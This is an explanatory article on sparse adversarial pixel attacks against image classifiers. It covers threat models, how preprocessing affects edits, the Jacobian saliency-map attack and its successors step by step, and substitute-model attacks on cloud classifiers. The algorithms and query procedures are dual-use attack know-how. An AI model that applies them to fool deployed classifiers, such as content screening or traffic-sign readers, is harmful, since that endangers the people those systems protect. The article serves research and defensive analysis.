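# Sparse adversarial perturbations against deployed image classifiers: what access an attacker needs and whether the pixel edits can reach the model

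## What the attacker can see, and what happens to an image before it is classified

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, although a person would still recognise what it shows. Most research on images has used faint noise spread over the whole picture. A sparse adversarial perturbation changes only a few pixels, sometimes just one, but may change them drastically.

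The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits two research groups with independently discovering, in 2013, how to compute adversarial examples for neural networks and simpler models. Sparse versions, which change only a few pixels, followed. The first came from methods that rank pixels by their influence, and later ones from evolutionary and random search. Image classifiers now help to screen uploaded photographs for abusive content and to read traffic signs for driving systems, so a reliable way to change a label with so few edits would matter. Whether an attacker can do this depends on what they can learn about the model and on what happens to the altered image before the model receives it.

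### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers, with one number per pixel for greyscale and three for colour (red, green and blue). Software commonly scales each number to between 0 and 1. The classifier is a mathematical function that turns this array into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits. It takes 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and returns ten probabilities. For a clearly written numeral, one probability is about 0.99 and the others are close to zero. A typical classifier of photographs takes 224 × 224 colour pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and returns scores for 1,000 classes.

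An attacker tries to lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The classifier mislabels the image once the margin falls below zero. That is enough for an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, but a targeted attack must give one chosen class the highest score.

A made-up classifier that labels two-pixel images "day" or "night" shows how an attacker might choose which pixel to edit. Its day score is 3*a* + 0.5*b*, where *a* and *b* are the pixel values, and its night score is always 2. An image with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6 has a day score of 2.7, which beats the night score by a margin of 0.7, so the label is "day". The gradient of the margin lists the rate at which the margin changes with each input number, which here is 3 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. Darkening *a* from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore lowers the margin to −0.2 and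 changes the label to "night", while darkening *b* all the way to black lowers the margin only to 0.4 and leaves the label as "day".

In this toy example the gradient is the same for every image, because the scores are straight-line formulas. A neural network puts its input through layers of curved functions, so its gradient differs from one image to the next and can be very steep in places. Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny network with two inputs, trained to compute the logical AND by outputting 1 if both inputs round to 1, and 0 otherwise. Given (1, 0.37), the network output 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer. Raising the second input by 0.06, to 0.43, changed the output to 0.95, which rounds to the wrong answer because 0.43 still rounds to 0. The gradient was small where either input was close to 0, so a small change there would have had much less effect on the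 output.

An attacker who has the model needs no special equipment to compute a gradient. Training software already computes gradients to adjust the weights, the numbers that determine what function the network computes. The attacker runs much the same calculation but holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels.

### Sparse and dense changes

The L0 count of a perturbation is the number of pixels that differ between the original and the altered image. The greyscale array below, with values from 0 (black) to 255 (white) as in most image files, shows the two ways an attacker can distribute changes across an image.

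| Version | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | L0 count | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120, 121, 119 | 122, 120, 118 | 121, 119, 120 | – | – |
| Dense | 122, 119, 121 | 120, 122, 120 | 119, 121, 118 | 9 | 2 |
| Sparse | 120, 121, 119 | 122, 255, 118 | 121, 119, 120 | 1 | 135 |

A dense perturbation changes all or most pixels, each by an amount too small to notice, such as 2 levels in 255. A sparse perturbation changes only a few pixels but can change them a lot, for example by putting a white dot in the middle of the image. People can often see such a change, but it does not alter what the picture shows. The usual rule for sparse attacks, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) states it, allows at most *k* pixels to change, each to any value. The limit *k* is small; *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial images, tested sparse attacks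 with *k* set at 10, 20, 50 and 100.

In colour images, some researchers count changed pixels and others count changed colour values. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, warn that results under the two rules are not directly comparable. A budget of 50 pixels lets an attacker change up to 150 colour values, while a budget of 50 colour values may cover as few as 17 pixels. Either budget allows changes to at most 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the 50,176 in a 224 × 224 image.

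The gradient is also less reliable when an attacker makes large changes to single pixels, because it describes the effect of a very small change. In the AND network, for example, a straight line through the two readings rises by 14 for each unit of input, so it predicts an output of about 9 at (1, 1), although the network cannot output more than 1. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that, for a change to one whole pixel, the gradient's prediction can differ from the true change in the margin by at most λ*C*/2, where *C* is the number of colour channels and λ bounds how quickly the gradient changes as that pixel moves through its range. Where the function curves sharply, this error can exceed the predicted change.

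The same paper tested the gradient's predictions partway through actual searches for sparse perturbations. On five classifiers for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in this research, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of altering one more pixel ranged from −0.21 to 0.04, so the predicted sizes were close to useless. The gradient was more useful for choosing a colour for a given pixel. Among the eight extreme colours, in which each of the three channels is either fully on or fully off, the gradient's choice was the most damaging in 15–23% of cases on ImageNet and 26–36% on nine classifiers of smaller photographs, compared with 12.5% by chance. Even an attacker with full access to the model therefore has to run it on each candidate edit to find out whether the edit works.

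### What the attacker knows

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Papernot and colleagues distinguish four goals: lowering the classifier's confidence, causing any wrong label, producing an input of any kind that receives a chosen label, and making one particular image receive a chosen label. They also list five sets of capabilities based on what the attacker knows, roughly from strongest to weakest. The right-hand columns of the table match these sets to the kinds of access that later authors distinguish.

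| Capability in the 2015 list | What the attacker holds | Kind of access | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and network architecture | The model, its weights, its training data and the training method | White-box | Exact gradients; retraining the model from scratch |
| Network architecture | The model and its weights | White-box | Exact gradients |
| Training data | A surrogate dataset drawn from the same source | Substitute model | Exact gradients of a different model |
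| Oracle | The ability to submit inputs and read the outputs | Score or label access | Estimates of the gradient, or a search for the point where the label changes |
| Samples | Input–output pairs that others produced | None of these | Passive study; perhaps material for a substitute |

White-box access here means having the architecture and the weights. The word "architecture" in the 2015 list already includes the weights, and Papernot and colleagues needed nothing beyond the second row for their own attack, which ranks pixels with an adversarial saliency map. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect, uses "white-box" the same way. NIST is less consistent. Its general definition of a white-box attacker includes access to the training data, and it classifies an attacker who has the model but not the data as "grey-box", yet its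 section on white-box evasion requires only the architecture and parameters. Having the training data hardly matters for finding a vulnerable pixel, because the gradient at a given image depends only on the weights and the image.

An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model to stand in for the target. In the early version that Mahmood and Rathbun describe, the attacker has part of the original training data, uses the target to label it, trains a new classifier on those labels, and computes gradients on that classifier. Later versions don't need the original data, and some don't need queries to the target. (A query means submitting one image to the target and receiving its output.) In each case the gradients are exact for the substitute but not for the target, so the attack depends on transfer, the tendency of an image altered to fool one model to fool another as well.

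Papernot and colleagues treated the oracle as a single capability, though they noted that the number or rate of queries might be limited. Later researchers distinguished targets that return scores from those that return only a label. The toy classifier shows why. Suppose an attacker who has never seen the formula darkens *b* to black. With score access, they see the margin fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and conclude that *b* matters a little. They then darken *a* by only 0.1, see the margin drop by another 0.3, and conclude that *a* matters a good deal more, having estimated the gradient by experiment. Testing every pixel of a 224 × 224 image this way takes more than 50,000 queries, so practical score-based attacks sample changes at random or keep whichever trial edits lower the margin.

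With label access, the same two experiments both return "day". The attacker cannot tell which pixel matters more, because the label does not change until the margin crosses zero. Label-only attacks therefore usually work near the decision boundary, where the label changes from one class to another. They start from an image that already receives the wrong label and move along the boundary towards the original, checking the label as they go. Attackers can find the boundary this way, but each query gives them little information.

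An attacker who has only samples, such as an intercepted batch of images with their labels, is in the weakest position because they cannot test how changing a pixel would affect the label. Papernot and colleagues compare the oracle to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, where the codebreaker picks the messages to be encrypted, and samples to a known-plaintext attack, where the codebreaker cannot choose them. They guessed that samples would be useful only in very large quantities.

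### From the object to the model input

Knowledge of the model is separate from control over its input. NIST lists the ability to alter the images a deployed model receives as a separate capability from querying the model or changing its parameters or code. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes a deployed system as a pipeline in which sensors or data stores supply the input, software processes it, the model computes an output, and a person or machine acts on the result. An attacker can try to interfere at any of these stages. Images go through quite a few steps before they reach the model.

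Light from an object passes through a lens to a sensor, and the camera's electronics turn the readings into pixels. The camera or an editing program then encodes the pixels as a file. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, point out that common formats such as PNG and JPEG keep only 256 levels for each colour value, while earlier attacks on models behind a query interface treated the values as continuous. This rounding affects dense perturbations more than sparse ones. A change of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale is about a quarter of one level, so adding it to an 8-bit original and rounding restores the original. If a sparse attacker sets colour values to exactly 0 or 1, rounding doesn't alter them, because the format can store both. JPEG compression also discards some of the picture's detail, but PNG compression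 does not.

The service then receives the file, may re-encode it, and decodes it back into an array. Networks have fixed input sizes. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) gives 224 × 224 for the widely used VGG19 and ResNet models, and *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) gives 299 × 299 for InceptionV3. Most photographs are larger, so the service has to crop them, shrink them, or both. Cropping a 256 × 256 image to its central 224 × 224 pixels discards 15,360 of 65,536 pixels, or 23%, and edits to those pixels have no effect. Resizing drops or blends pixels, depending on the method. Finally, normalisation shifts and rescales the values to the range used in training, without losing information.

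Sitawarin and colleagues write *t* for the preprocessing and *f* for the classifier, so the system computes *f*(*t*(*x*)) for an uploaded image *x*, where the array *t*(*x*) is the model input. Many different uploads produce the same model input, and an attacker who has worked out the ideal model input still needs to find an upload that produces it. The L0 count also depends on whether it is taken before or after resizing. When a service shrinks a 1024 × 1024 photograph to 224 × 224, one pixel of the model input covers as much of the image as about 21 pixels of the file.

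An outsider, someone with no account and no access to the files, has to alter the object, the scene or the lens before the image is captured. The edit then passes through the camera and every later processing step. A user of the service can edit the file itself. If the service accepts images of any size, the user can upload a lossless file that already has the dimensions of the model input, so that cropping and resizing don't change it. The user has to know those dimensions, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that a few hundred queries were often enough to identify common preprocessing steps. An insider, such as an employee or someone who has broken into the servers, may be able to change the array after decoding or write the model input directly. Insiders may also be able to rewrite the output, so altering pixels is worth the trouble to them only where the images are less well guarded than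 the labels.

In published experiments, the attacker can often edit the image after it has been resized and cropped, as an insider could, regardless of what the paper assumes about knowledge of the model. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), for instance, the researchers resized and cropped each image before applying the perturbation, then clipped the values to the permitted range and normalised them, so the edit itself was never resized or cropped. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that earlier transfer studies had often fed altered images straight into the target model, and that the models were less vulnerable once their default preprocessing was restored. Sitawarin and colleagues found that one preprocessing step could make label-only attacks up to seven times less effective. They measured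 dense perturbations by overall size, so the figure does not carry over to sparse ones, but attacking a bare model clearly differs from attacking a service.

An attacker may be able to work out which pixels to change but not get the change to the model, or the reverse. Someone with the weights of a traffic-sign classifier can compute an effective pixel edit but may have no way to make a roadside camera record it. A customer of an online service may be able to submit any array but have only the returned labels to work out which one to submit. Any claim that a few altered pixels defeat a classifier in use therefore depends on both how the attacker found the pixels and whether the edit reached the model input intact.

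## Full access to the model: the saliency-map attack on a digit classifier

An attacker who has a classifier's architecture and weights can calculate how every output responds to every pixel. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues published in 2015, uses those calculations to choose which pixels to change. The attacker picks a wrong label, and the algorithm brightens two pixels at a time until the classifier returns that label or the edits reach a limit. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) describes JSMA as the first sparse attack.

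### The matrix of derivatives

The algorithm first works out how strongly each pixel affects each class score. The results form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one entry for every combination of pixel and class:

∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ, for pixels i = 1, …, 784 and classes j = 0, …, 9

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, from 0 to 1, and Zⱼ is the score of class j. The digit classifier has 784 inputs and ten outputs, so its Jacobian has 7,840 entries.

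The attacker computes the entries layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds a constant (the bias) and puts the sum through an activation function. The chain rule of calculus gives the neuron's derivative with respect to a pixel:

∂h/∂xᵢ = f′(w·g + b) × (w · ∂g/∂xᵢ)

In this formula, h is the neuron's output, g is the list of outputs from the previous layer, w and b are the neuron's weights and bias, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. The first layer's derivatives depend only on the weights and the pixels. Each later layer's derivatives are computed from those of the layer before it, up to the class scores. The method works on any network without loops whose activation functions are differentiable, and standard training already requires differentiable functions.

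A classifier usually converts its raw scores into probabilities in a final step called softmax. Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives of the ten raw scores rather than the probabilities, because softmax produced extreme derivatives that made the saliency map less accurate. Probabilities always add up to 1, so a gain for one class means a loss among the others, but brightening a pixel can raise all ten raw scores at once. The formula for choosing pixels therefore has to check the target class and the other classes separately.

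### Choosing the pixels

For a target class t, the algorithm reduces each pixel's row of the Jacobian to two numbers:

A = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ  (the effect on the target class)

B = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ  (the combined effect on all the other classes)

The adversarial saliency map then gives the pixel a score:

S = 0 if A < 0 or B > 0; otherwise S = A × |B|

The condition on A excludes pixels that would lower the target's score if brightened, and the condition on B excludes those that would raise the combined score of the other classes if brightened. Multiplying A by the absolute value of B favours pixels that do well on both. For example, a pixel with A = 2 and B = −3 scores 6, while one with A = 5 and B = −0.1 scores 0.5. An attacker who wants to darken pixels reverses both conditions.

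Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the algorithm scores pairs. It adds the two pixels' A values, adds their B values, and applies the same conditions to the sums. Papernot and colleagues give an example of two pixels that fail individually but succeed as a pair:

| | A (target class) | B (other classes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0.1 | Rejected, because B is above zero |
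| Pixel 2 | −0.5 | −6 | Rejected, because A is below zero |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | Accepted, with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

Brightening pixel 1 raises the target class's score a lot but also slightly raises the other classes' scores. Brightening pixel 2 lowers the other classes' scores a lot but also slightly lowers the target's. Brightening both raises the target's score and lowers the others', because each pixel's large effect outweighs the other's small one. Groups of three would offer more combinations, but 784 pixels form about 80 million such groups, compared with 306,936 pairs.

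### Changing the pixels and stopping

The algorithm adds a fixed amount, θ, to both pixels of the highest-scoring pair. In their main experiment, Papernot and colleagues set θ to 1, the full range of pixel values, so both pixels went to full brightness and the algorithm dropped them from the search. The algorithm then recomputes the Jacobian for the altered image, because the derivatives change with the image, and looks for another pair. It never undoes an edit, even one that later edits have made unnecessary, so a smaller set of pixels might also have worked.

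The search ends when the classifier returns the target label, when no pixels remain to change, or when the algorithm reaches a maximum number of steps. The attacker sets that maximum by choosing Υ, the largest percentage of pixels that may change:

maximum steps = ⌊784 × Υ / (2 × 100)⌋

The 2 in the formula is there because each step changes two pixels, and the brackets mean rounding down. With Υ at 14.5, the value in the main experiment, the algorithm could take up to 56 steps and change up to 112 pixels.

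### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a version of LeNet, an early neural network for reading handwriting. They trained it on 60,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale digits, and it labelled 99.41% of the test digits correctly. In a first trial, they took one example of each digit and tried to make the network classify it as each of the other nine, with no limit on the number of edits. All 90 attempts succeeded, both when the algorithm brightened pixels and when it darkened them. They also ran the algorithm on a blank image, once for each target digit. The network classified each result as the target digit, and a person could recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5.

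The main experiment used 30,000 digits, 10,000 each from the training, validation and test sets. The attack tried to make the network give each digit each of the nine wrong labels, and 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784, and took less than a second each. The success rate was 97.05% for both training and test digits, so it made no difference whether the network had been trained on the image. An attacker who would accept any wrong label has an easier task, since only one of the nine attempts on a digit has to succeed.

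Darkening pixels worked less well when tested on a larger scale, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to the information lost when pixels are removed. The brightening attack had the most trouble when it started from a 0, 2 or 8, or when the target was a 1 or 7. One likely reason is that it could add strokes but not erase them, and a 1 has few strokes.

The researchers showed original and altered images to participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. Participants correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits. They named about 90% correctly when the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels to full brightness, and 71% when it had changed more. The researchers conclude that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but their questions tested only whether the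 digit was legible, and participants could have noticed the changed pixels and still named the digit correctly.

Software could detect the specks. Papernot and colleagues added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and the total was always higher for altered digits than for unaltered ones, although they warned that this check might fail on other kinds of image. Retraining the network with 18,000 altered digits helped less, lowering the attack's success rate by 7.2% and raising the average number of changed pixels by 37.5%.

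### Who can run the attack

JSMA requires only the model's architecture and weights, not the training data or any response from the deployed system. The developer has this access, and so does an employee or intruder who can copy the model file. Anyone has it if a company deploys a published model with its weights unchanged. If the company first trains the model further on its own images, the attacker can only compute derivatives of the published version, and the attack depends on transfer, meaning that images altered to fool that version must also fool the deployed one.

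The attacker searches for pixels to change entirely on their own computer and sends the target system one finished image, so limits on the number of queries don't prevent the attack. A single image also gives monitoring for unusual batches little to detect. *USAD*, for example, compares a window of recent images with a clean reference set, and tests windows in which at least 20% of the images are adversarial. One altered image would be a much smaller share of a busy service's traffic.

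The attacker also has to get the altered pixels to the model. Papernot and colleagues edited the 784 numbers that the network receives, with no camera, compression or resizing in between. An attacker could upload the same altered digit to a service that accepts lossless 28 × 28 images. The experiment does not show whether the edits would work on a digit written on paper and photographed.

### Why the search does not scale

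An image with *n* input numbers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the image size. JSMA rescores every pair at each step, except those containing a pixel it has already changed.

| Input | Numbers | Pairs to score at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 306,936 |
| Small colour photograph, 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
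| Typical classifier of photographs, 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 11,329,264,128 |

Storing the scores for the largest input at four bytes each would take about 45 gigabytes. If one step on a digit takes a hundredth of a second and the time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, one step on the photograph would take about six minutes. Changing 4% of the values, as on the digits, would take about 3,000 steps, or nearly two weeks for one image.

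The derivatives themselves still take little computation, even for a classifier with 1,000 classes, because the formula needs only the target's derivatives and the sum over the other classes, and two gradient calculations supply both. An attacker could also avoid the pair search by using probabilities instead of raw scores. For probabilities, B always equals −A, so a pair's score is the square of its combined A, and the best pair is the two pixels with the highest A values.

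A faster search would still choose edits using derivatives, which are reliable only for tiny changes, even though each edit moves a pixel across its whole range. Combey and colleagues acknowledge that neither JSMA nor their improved versions of it scale to large inputs.

### Later versions of JSMA

Those improvements address a flaw in how JSMA treats the other classes. B counts every class other than the target equally, including classes whose probability is already near zero. Suppose a classifier gives four classes the probabilities 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, the attacker wants the second class, and brightening a certain pixel changes the four raw scores at rates of 3, 1, 0 and −6. JSMA accepts this pixel because A is 1 and B is 3 + 0 − 6 = −3. But the only class whose score falls already has a probability of 0, and the leading class's score rises three times as fast as the target's, so brightening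 the pixel makes the target less likely.

Combey and colleagues corrected this in Weighted JSMA by multiplying each wrong class's derivative by that class's current probability. In the example, B becomes 0.50 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 + 0 × (−6) = 1.5, above zero, so the algorithm rejects the pixel. Their Taylor JSMA also multiplies each derivative by 1 − xᵢ, which is how much the pixel can still brighten. A pixel already at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, so brightening it has little effect even if its derivative is large.

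With the same 14.5% limit as in 2015, Combey and colleagues attacked a LeNet that labelled 99.49% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The original JSMA succeeded in 87.34% of attempts, the weighted version in 96.98% and the Taylor version in 98.68%. The original changed 44.63 pixels on average, and the Taylor version changed 35.50. The original's success rate was almost ten percentage points lower than in 2015, which they attribute to their network being better trained. When they trained another LeNet to a slightly lower test accuracy, 98.94%, JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts. The well-known 97% success rate thus depends partly on the network attacked, and small differences in training can change it considerably.

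Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, removed the need to choose a target. Their non-targeted version lowers the score of the correct class and stops at any wrong label. Maximal JSMA considers every class, and both brightening and darkening, at each step. On MNIST it fooled the network on every test digit the network had classified correctly, changing 14.9 pixels on average. These extra options did not always reduce the number of edits, because the best pair of pixels to change next may not begin the shortest sequence. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Maximal JSMA needed 19.1 changes on average, while the ordinary attack needed 15.5 when Wiyatno and Xu ran it against every possible target and kept the quickest success.

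The attack was also tested against defensive distillation, which retrains a network on softened probabilities and leaves the derivatives of its final probabilities close to zero. Versions of JSMA that used those derivatives fooled the defended networks on at most 5% of images, while versions that used the derivatives of the raw scores succeeded on 95.6% to 100%. The defence flattens only the last step of the calculation, which turns scores into probabilities, so an attacker with the weights can take the derivatives one step earlier.

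Combey and colleagues applied the untargeted versions to GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They attacked a network that labelled 95.83% of the test images correctly. They compared these versions with a sparse attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which starts from a dense perturbation and repeatedly removes the changes that matter least. The table shows the results on 1,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels. The JSMA versions could change at most 3.7% of each image's 3,072 colour values.

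| Attack (any wrong label) | Success rate | Colour values changed, on average | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 1 hour |
| Non-targeted Taylor JSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 11 minutes |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Maximal Weighted JSMA | 99.37% | 15.52 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Carlini–Wagner sparse attack | 97.81% | 13.56 | 72 hours |

Sixteen colour values lie in at most 16 of the image's 1,024 pixels, so an attacker who has the model's weights and can edit the pixel array needs to change very little. Combey and colleagues argue that attackers could disrupt self-driving cars "with relative ease" by computing the edits on a substitute model. Their experiments do not show that attackers could get those edits into a car's camera images. They edited photographs that had already been cropped and shrunk. A car's camera captures a sign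 from changing distances and angles, so a painted dot would not stay on the same pixel from one frame to the next.

### White-box sparse attacks today

Most newer white-box attacks avoid scoring pairs of pixels by adjusting many pixels together and reducing the number of changes as they go. SparseFool, from 2019, approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and looks for a few pixel changes that cross it. It minimises the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to concentrate the perturbation in a few values. PGD₀ takes gradient steps over the whole image and then keeps only the *k* pixels with the largest changes. *SegPAR* (2026), a paper on sparse attacks against image segmentation, reports that PGD₀ tends to get stuck on a set of pixels that no small adjustment improves, even though a better set exists.

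*Sparse-PGD* (2024) tackles this by separating the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. It represents the perturbation as a product:

δ = p × m

Here p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel, and m is a mask with 1 at the *k* selected pixels and 0 elsewhere. A gradient method cannot gradually turn a 0 into a 1, so the algorithm keeps a continuous score for each pixel, adjusts the scores by gradient, and selects the *k* highest. It updates the colours with two kinds of gradient, one restricted to the selected pixels and one covering the whole image. The whole-image gradient also improves the colours proposed for unselected pixels, so a pixel that enters the mask later already has a useful colour. Each step takes a few gradient calculations, even on a large photograph.

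The Sparse-PGD paper reports that its attack outperforms other white-box sparse attacks. But to test how well a model resists sparse attacks, the paper combines Sparse-PGD with an attack that uses no gradients, in a package called Sparse-AutoAttack. A developer who runs only a gradient-based attack could conclude that a model is robust when the attack has simply failed to find a perturbation that works.

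Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, take a different approach and do not fix *k* in advance. Their attack, ATOS, adds a penalty for each group of values that it changes:

penalty = 1 − exp(−(sum of squared changes in the group) / 2σ²)

With σ at 0.1, the penalty for changing a single value by 0.5 is almost exactly 1, while the penalty for a change of 0.01 is about 0.005. The sum of the penalties is a smooth approximation of the L0 count, which a gradient method can reduce. If a group contains the three colour values of one pixel, changing a second colour in that pixel adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the sum approximates the number of changed pixels. Larger, overlapping groups push the edits into connected patches. Heshmati and colleagues report 100% success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But an attack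 with no fixed limit on the number of pixels can keep changing more of them until the label changes, so the number of changed pixels is a better measure of its strength than the success rate.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) use "sparse" more loosely in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They ignore tiny changes, which they argue people cannot see, and measure how far the total change concentrates in a few pixels. A perturbation can score well on their measures and still alter every pixel, so their findings, which include tests on GTSRB, do not show how many pixels an attacker with a strict limit would need to change.

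JSMA is still used, especially on inputs small enough for its search. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies it to data from industrial equipment, and *ARMOR* (2026) includes it among several attacks on classifiers that separate real images from fake ones. Sparse-PGD and ATOS are more practical for large photographs, but they require the same access as JSMA did in 2015. Heshmati and colleagues present such attacks mainly as tools for analysing a model and training it to resist them, which is done by people who already have the weights.

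## A copied model: the attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google classifiers

An attacker without a classifier's weights can train a substitute model and rely on transfer. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried this on a digit classifier accessible only through MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, and then on classifiers at Amazon and Google. The MetaMind, Amazon and Google classifiers mislabelled 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered digits, respectively. All three rates come from a dense attack, so they are little evidence of whether a copy is good enough to find a few decisive pixels. Later experiments with sparse perturbations produced lower and much more variable rates.

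### Training the substitute

The attacker in these experiments had only label access and none of the target's training data. The procedure for training the substitute has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of images of the kind the target classifies, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
3. Submit the images to the target and record the label it returns for each.
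4. Train the substitute on those images and labels.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set, and return to step 3.

The fifth step uses the substitute's own derivatives:

new image = x + λ × sign(∂F_c/∂x)

Here x is an existing image, c is the label the target gave it, and F_c is the substitute's output for that class. The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel, and λ was 0.1, so every pixel changes by 0.1 in the direction that raises the substitute's output for c. For example, two pixels with values of 0.20 and 0.70 and derivatives of 0.8 and −0.3 become 0.30 and 0.60 in the new image.

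The attacker needs a rule for choosing images because submitting every possible image is impossible. Papernot and colleagues first tried adding random noise to create new images, but the substitutes failed to learn from them. The substitute's derivatives point towards images where its output changes quickly, and the target's labels for those images give more information about where the target's decision boundaries lie.

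Each round doubles the set, so *n* starting images require *n* × 2^ρ queries over ρ rounds. For 100 starting images, that is 800 queries over three rounds and 6,400 over six. To slow this growth, the researchers let the set double for the first three rounds and then added only 400 randomly selected new images per round. Six rounds then took 100 × 2³ + 400 × 3 = 2,000 queries. The researchers also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds, which made the substitute agree with the target more often.

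### The MetaMind experiment

Papernot and colleagues opened a MetaMind account, uploaded 50,000 MNIST training digits and let the service train a classifier automatically. Training took 36 hours, and the classifier labelled 94.97% of the validation digits correctly. MetaMind returned a label for each image they submitted but did not reveal the architecture or weights.

The researchers trained two substitutes, one starting from 150 digits in the MNIST test set and the other from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the first substitute labelled 81.20% of the unused test digits correctly and the second 67.00%. Both were much less accurate than the target, but the attack only requires decision boundaries similar enough to the target's that images altered to fool the substitute also fool the target. The researchers used each substitute to alter all 10,000 MNIST test digits.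 MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the images altered using the first substitute and 78.72% of those altered using the second, so the attack still worked when the starting digits came from outside MNIST.

The paper reports 6,400 labelled images, which is what the formula gives for a starting set of 100 hand-drawn digits. The substitute model used in the attack with the 84.24% rate started with 150 images, for which the formula gives 9,600.

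The researchers also attacked a traffic-sign classifier of their own, trained on GTSRB. Each image contains 3,072 numbers instead of 784, and they started with 500 or 1,000 images instead of 100 or 150. By the same formula, six rounds would take 32,000 or 64,000 queries. The target mislabelled between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs. Signs altered using the least accurate of the three substitutes fooled the target at least as often as those altered using the other two.

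The substitute's architecture mattered somewhat more. On another digit classifier, the transfer rate was 75.74% when the substitute had the target's architecture, and between 43.48% and 65.95% for eight other architectures. Convolutional layers detect local patterns by passing small filters over the image, and the three substitutes without them had the lowest rates.

### The Amazon and Google experiments

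Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, describe the other two attacks in more detail. They uploaded the MNIST digits as a table of pixel values to Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API, and each service trained a classifier on them. Amazon's classifier labelled 92.17% of the test digits correctly and Google's 92%. Amazon also returned confidence values, but the researchers ignored them so that the attack used only the predicted labels.

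The researchers tried two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a logistic regression. Logistic regression is much simpler and computes each class's raw score as a weighted sum of the pixels. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 altered digit images that each target mislabelled.

| Substitute | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
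| Logistic regression, with both refinements | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| Neural network, with both refinements | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

The targets would have mislabelled about 8% of the unaltered test digits, so the attack did not cause every error in the table.

Amazon's high rate is also partly due to the type of model it used. According to Amazon's documentation, the service trained logistic regressions. In the researchers' other tests, more than 94% of images altered to fool one logistic regression also fooled another. Neural networks were harder to fool with images made on a different model. When the researchers altered digits using each of five types of model, a neural network mislabelled between 0.82% and 38.27% of them, depending on the type. Google did not disclose what type of model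 it used.

The researchers created all three target classifiers under their own accounts and reported the attacks to the companies. They did not attack a classifier that the companies used in their own products or that another customer relied on. The Amazon and Google models took rows of pixel values, so the experiments did not test whether the changes would survive the decoding, resizing and compression of an uploaded photograph.

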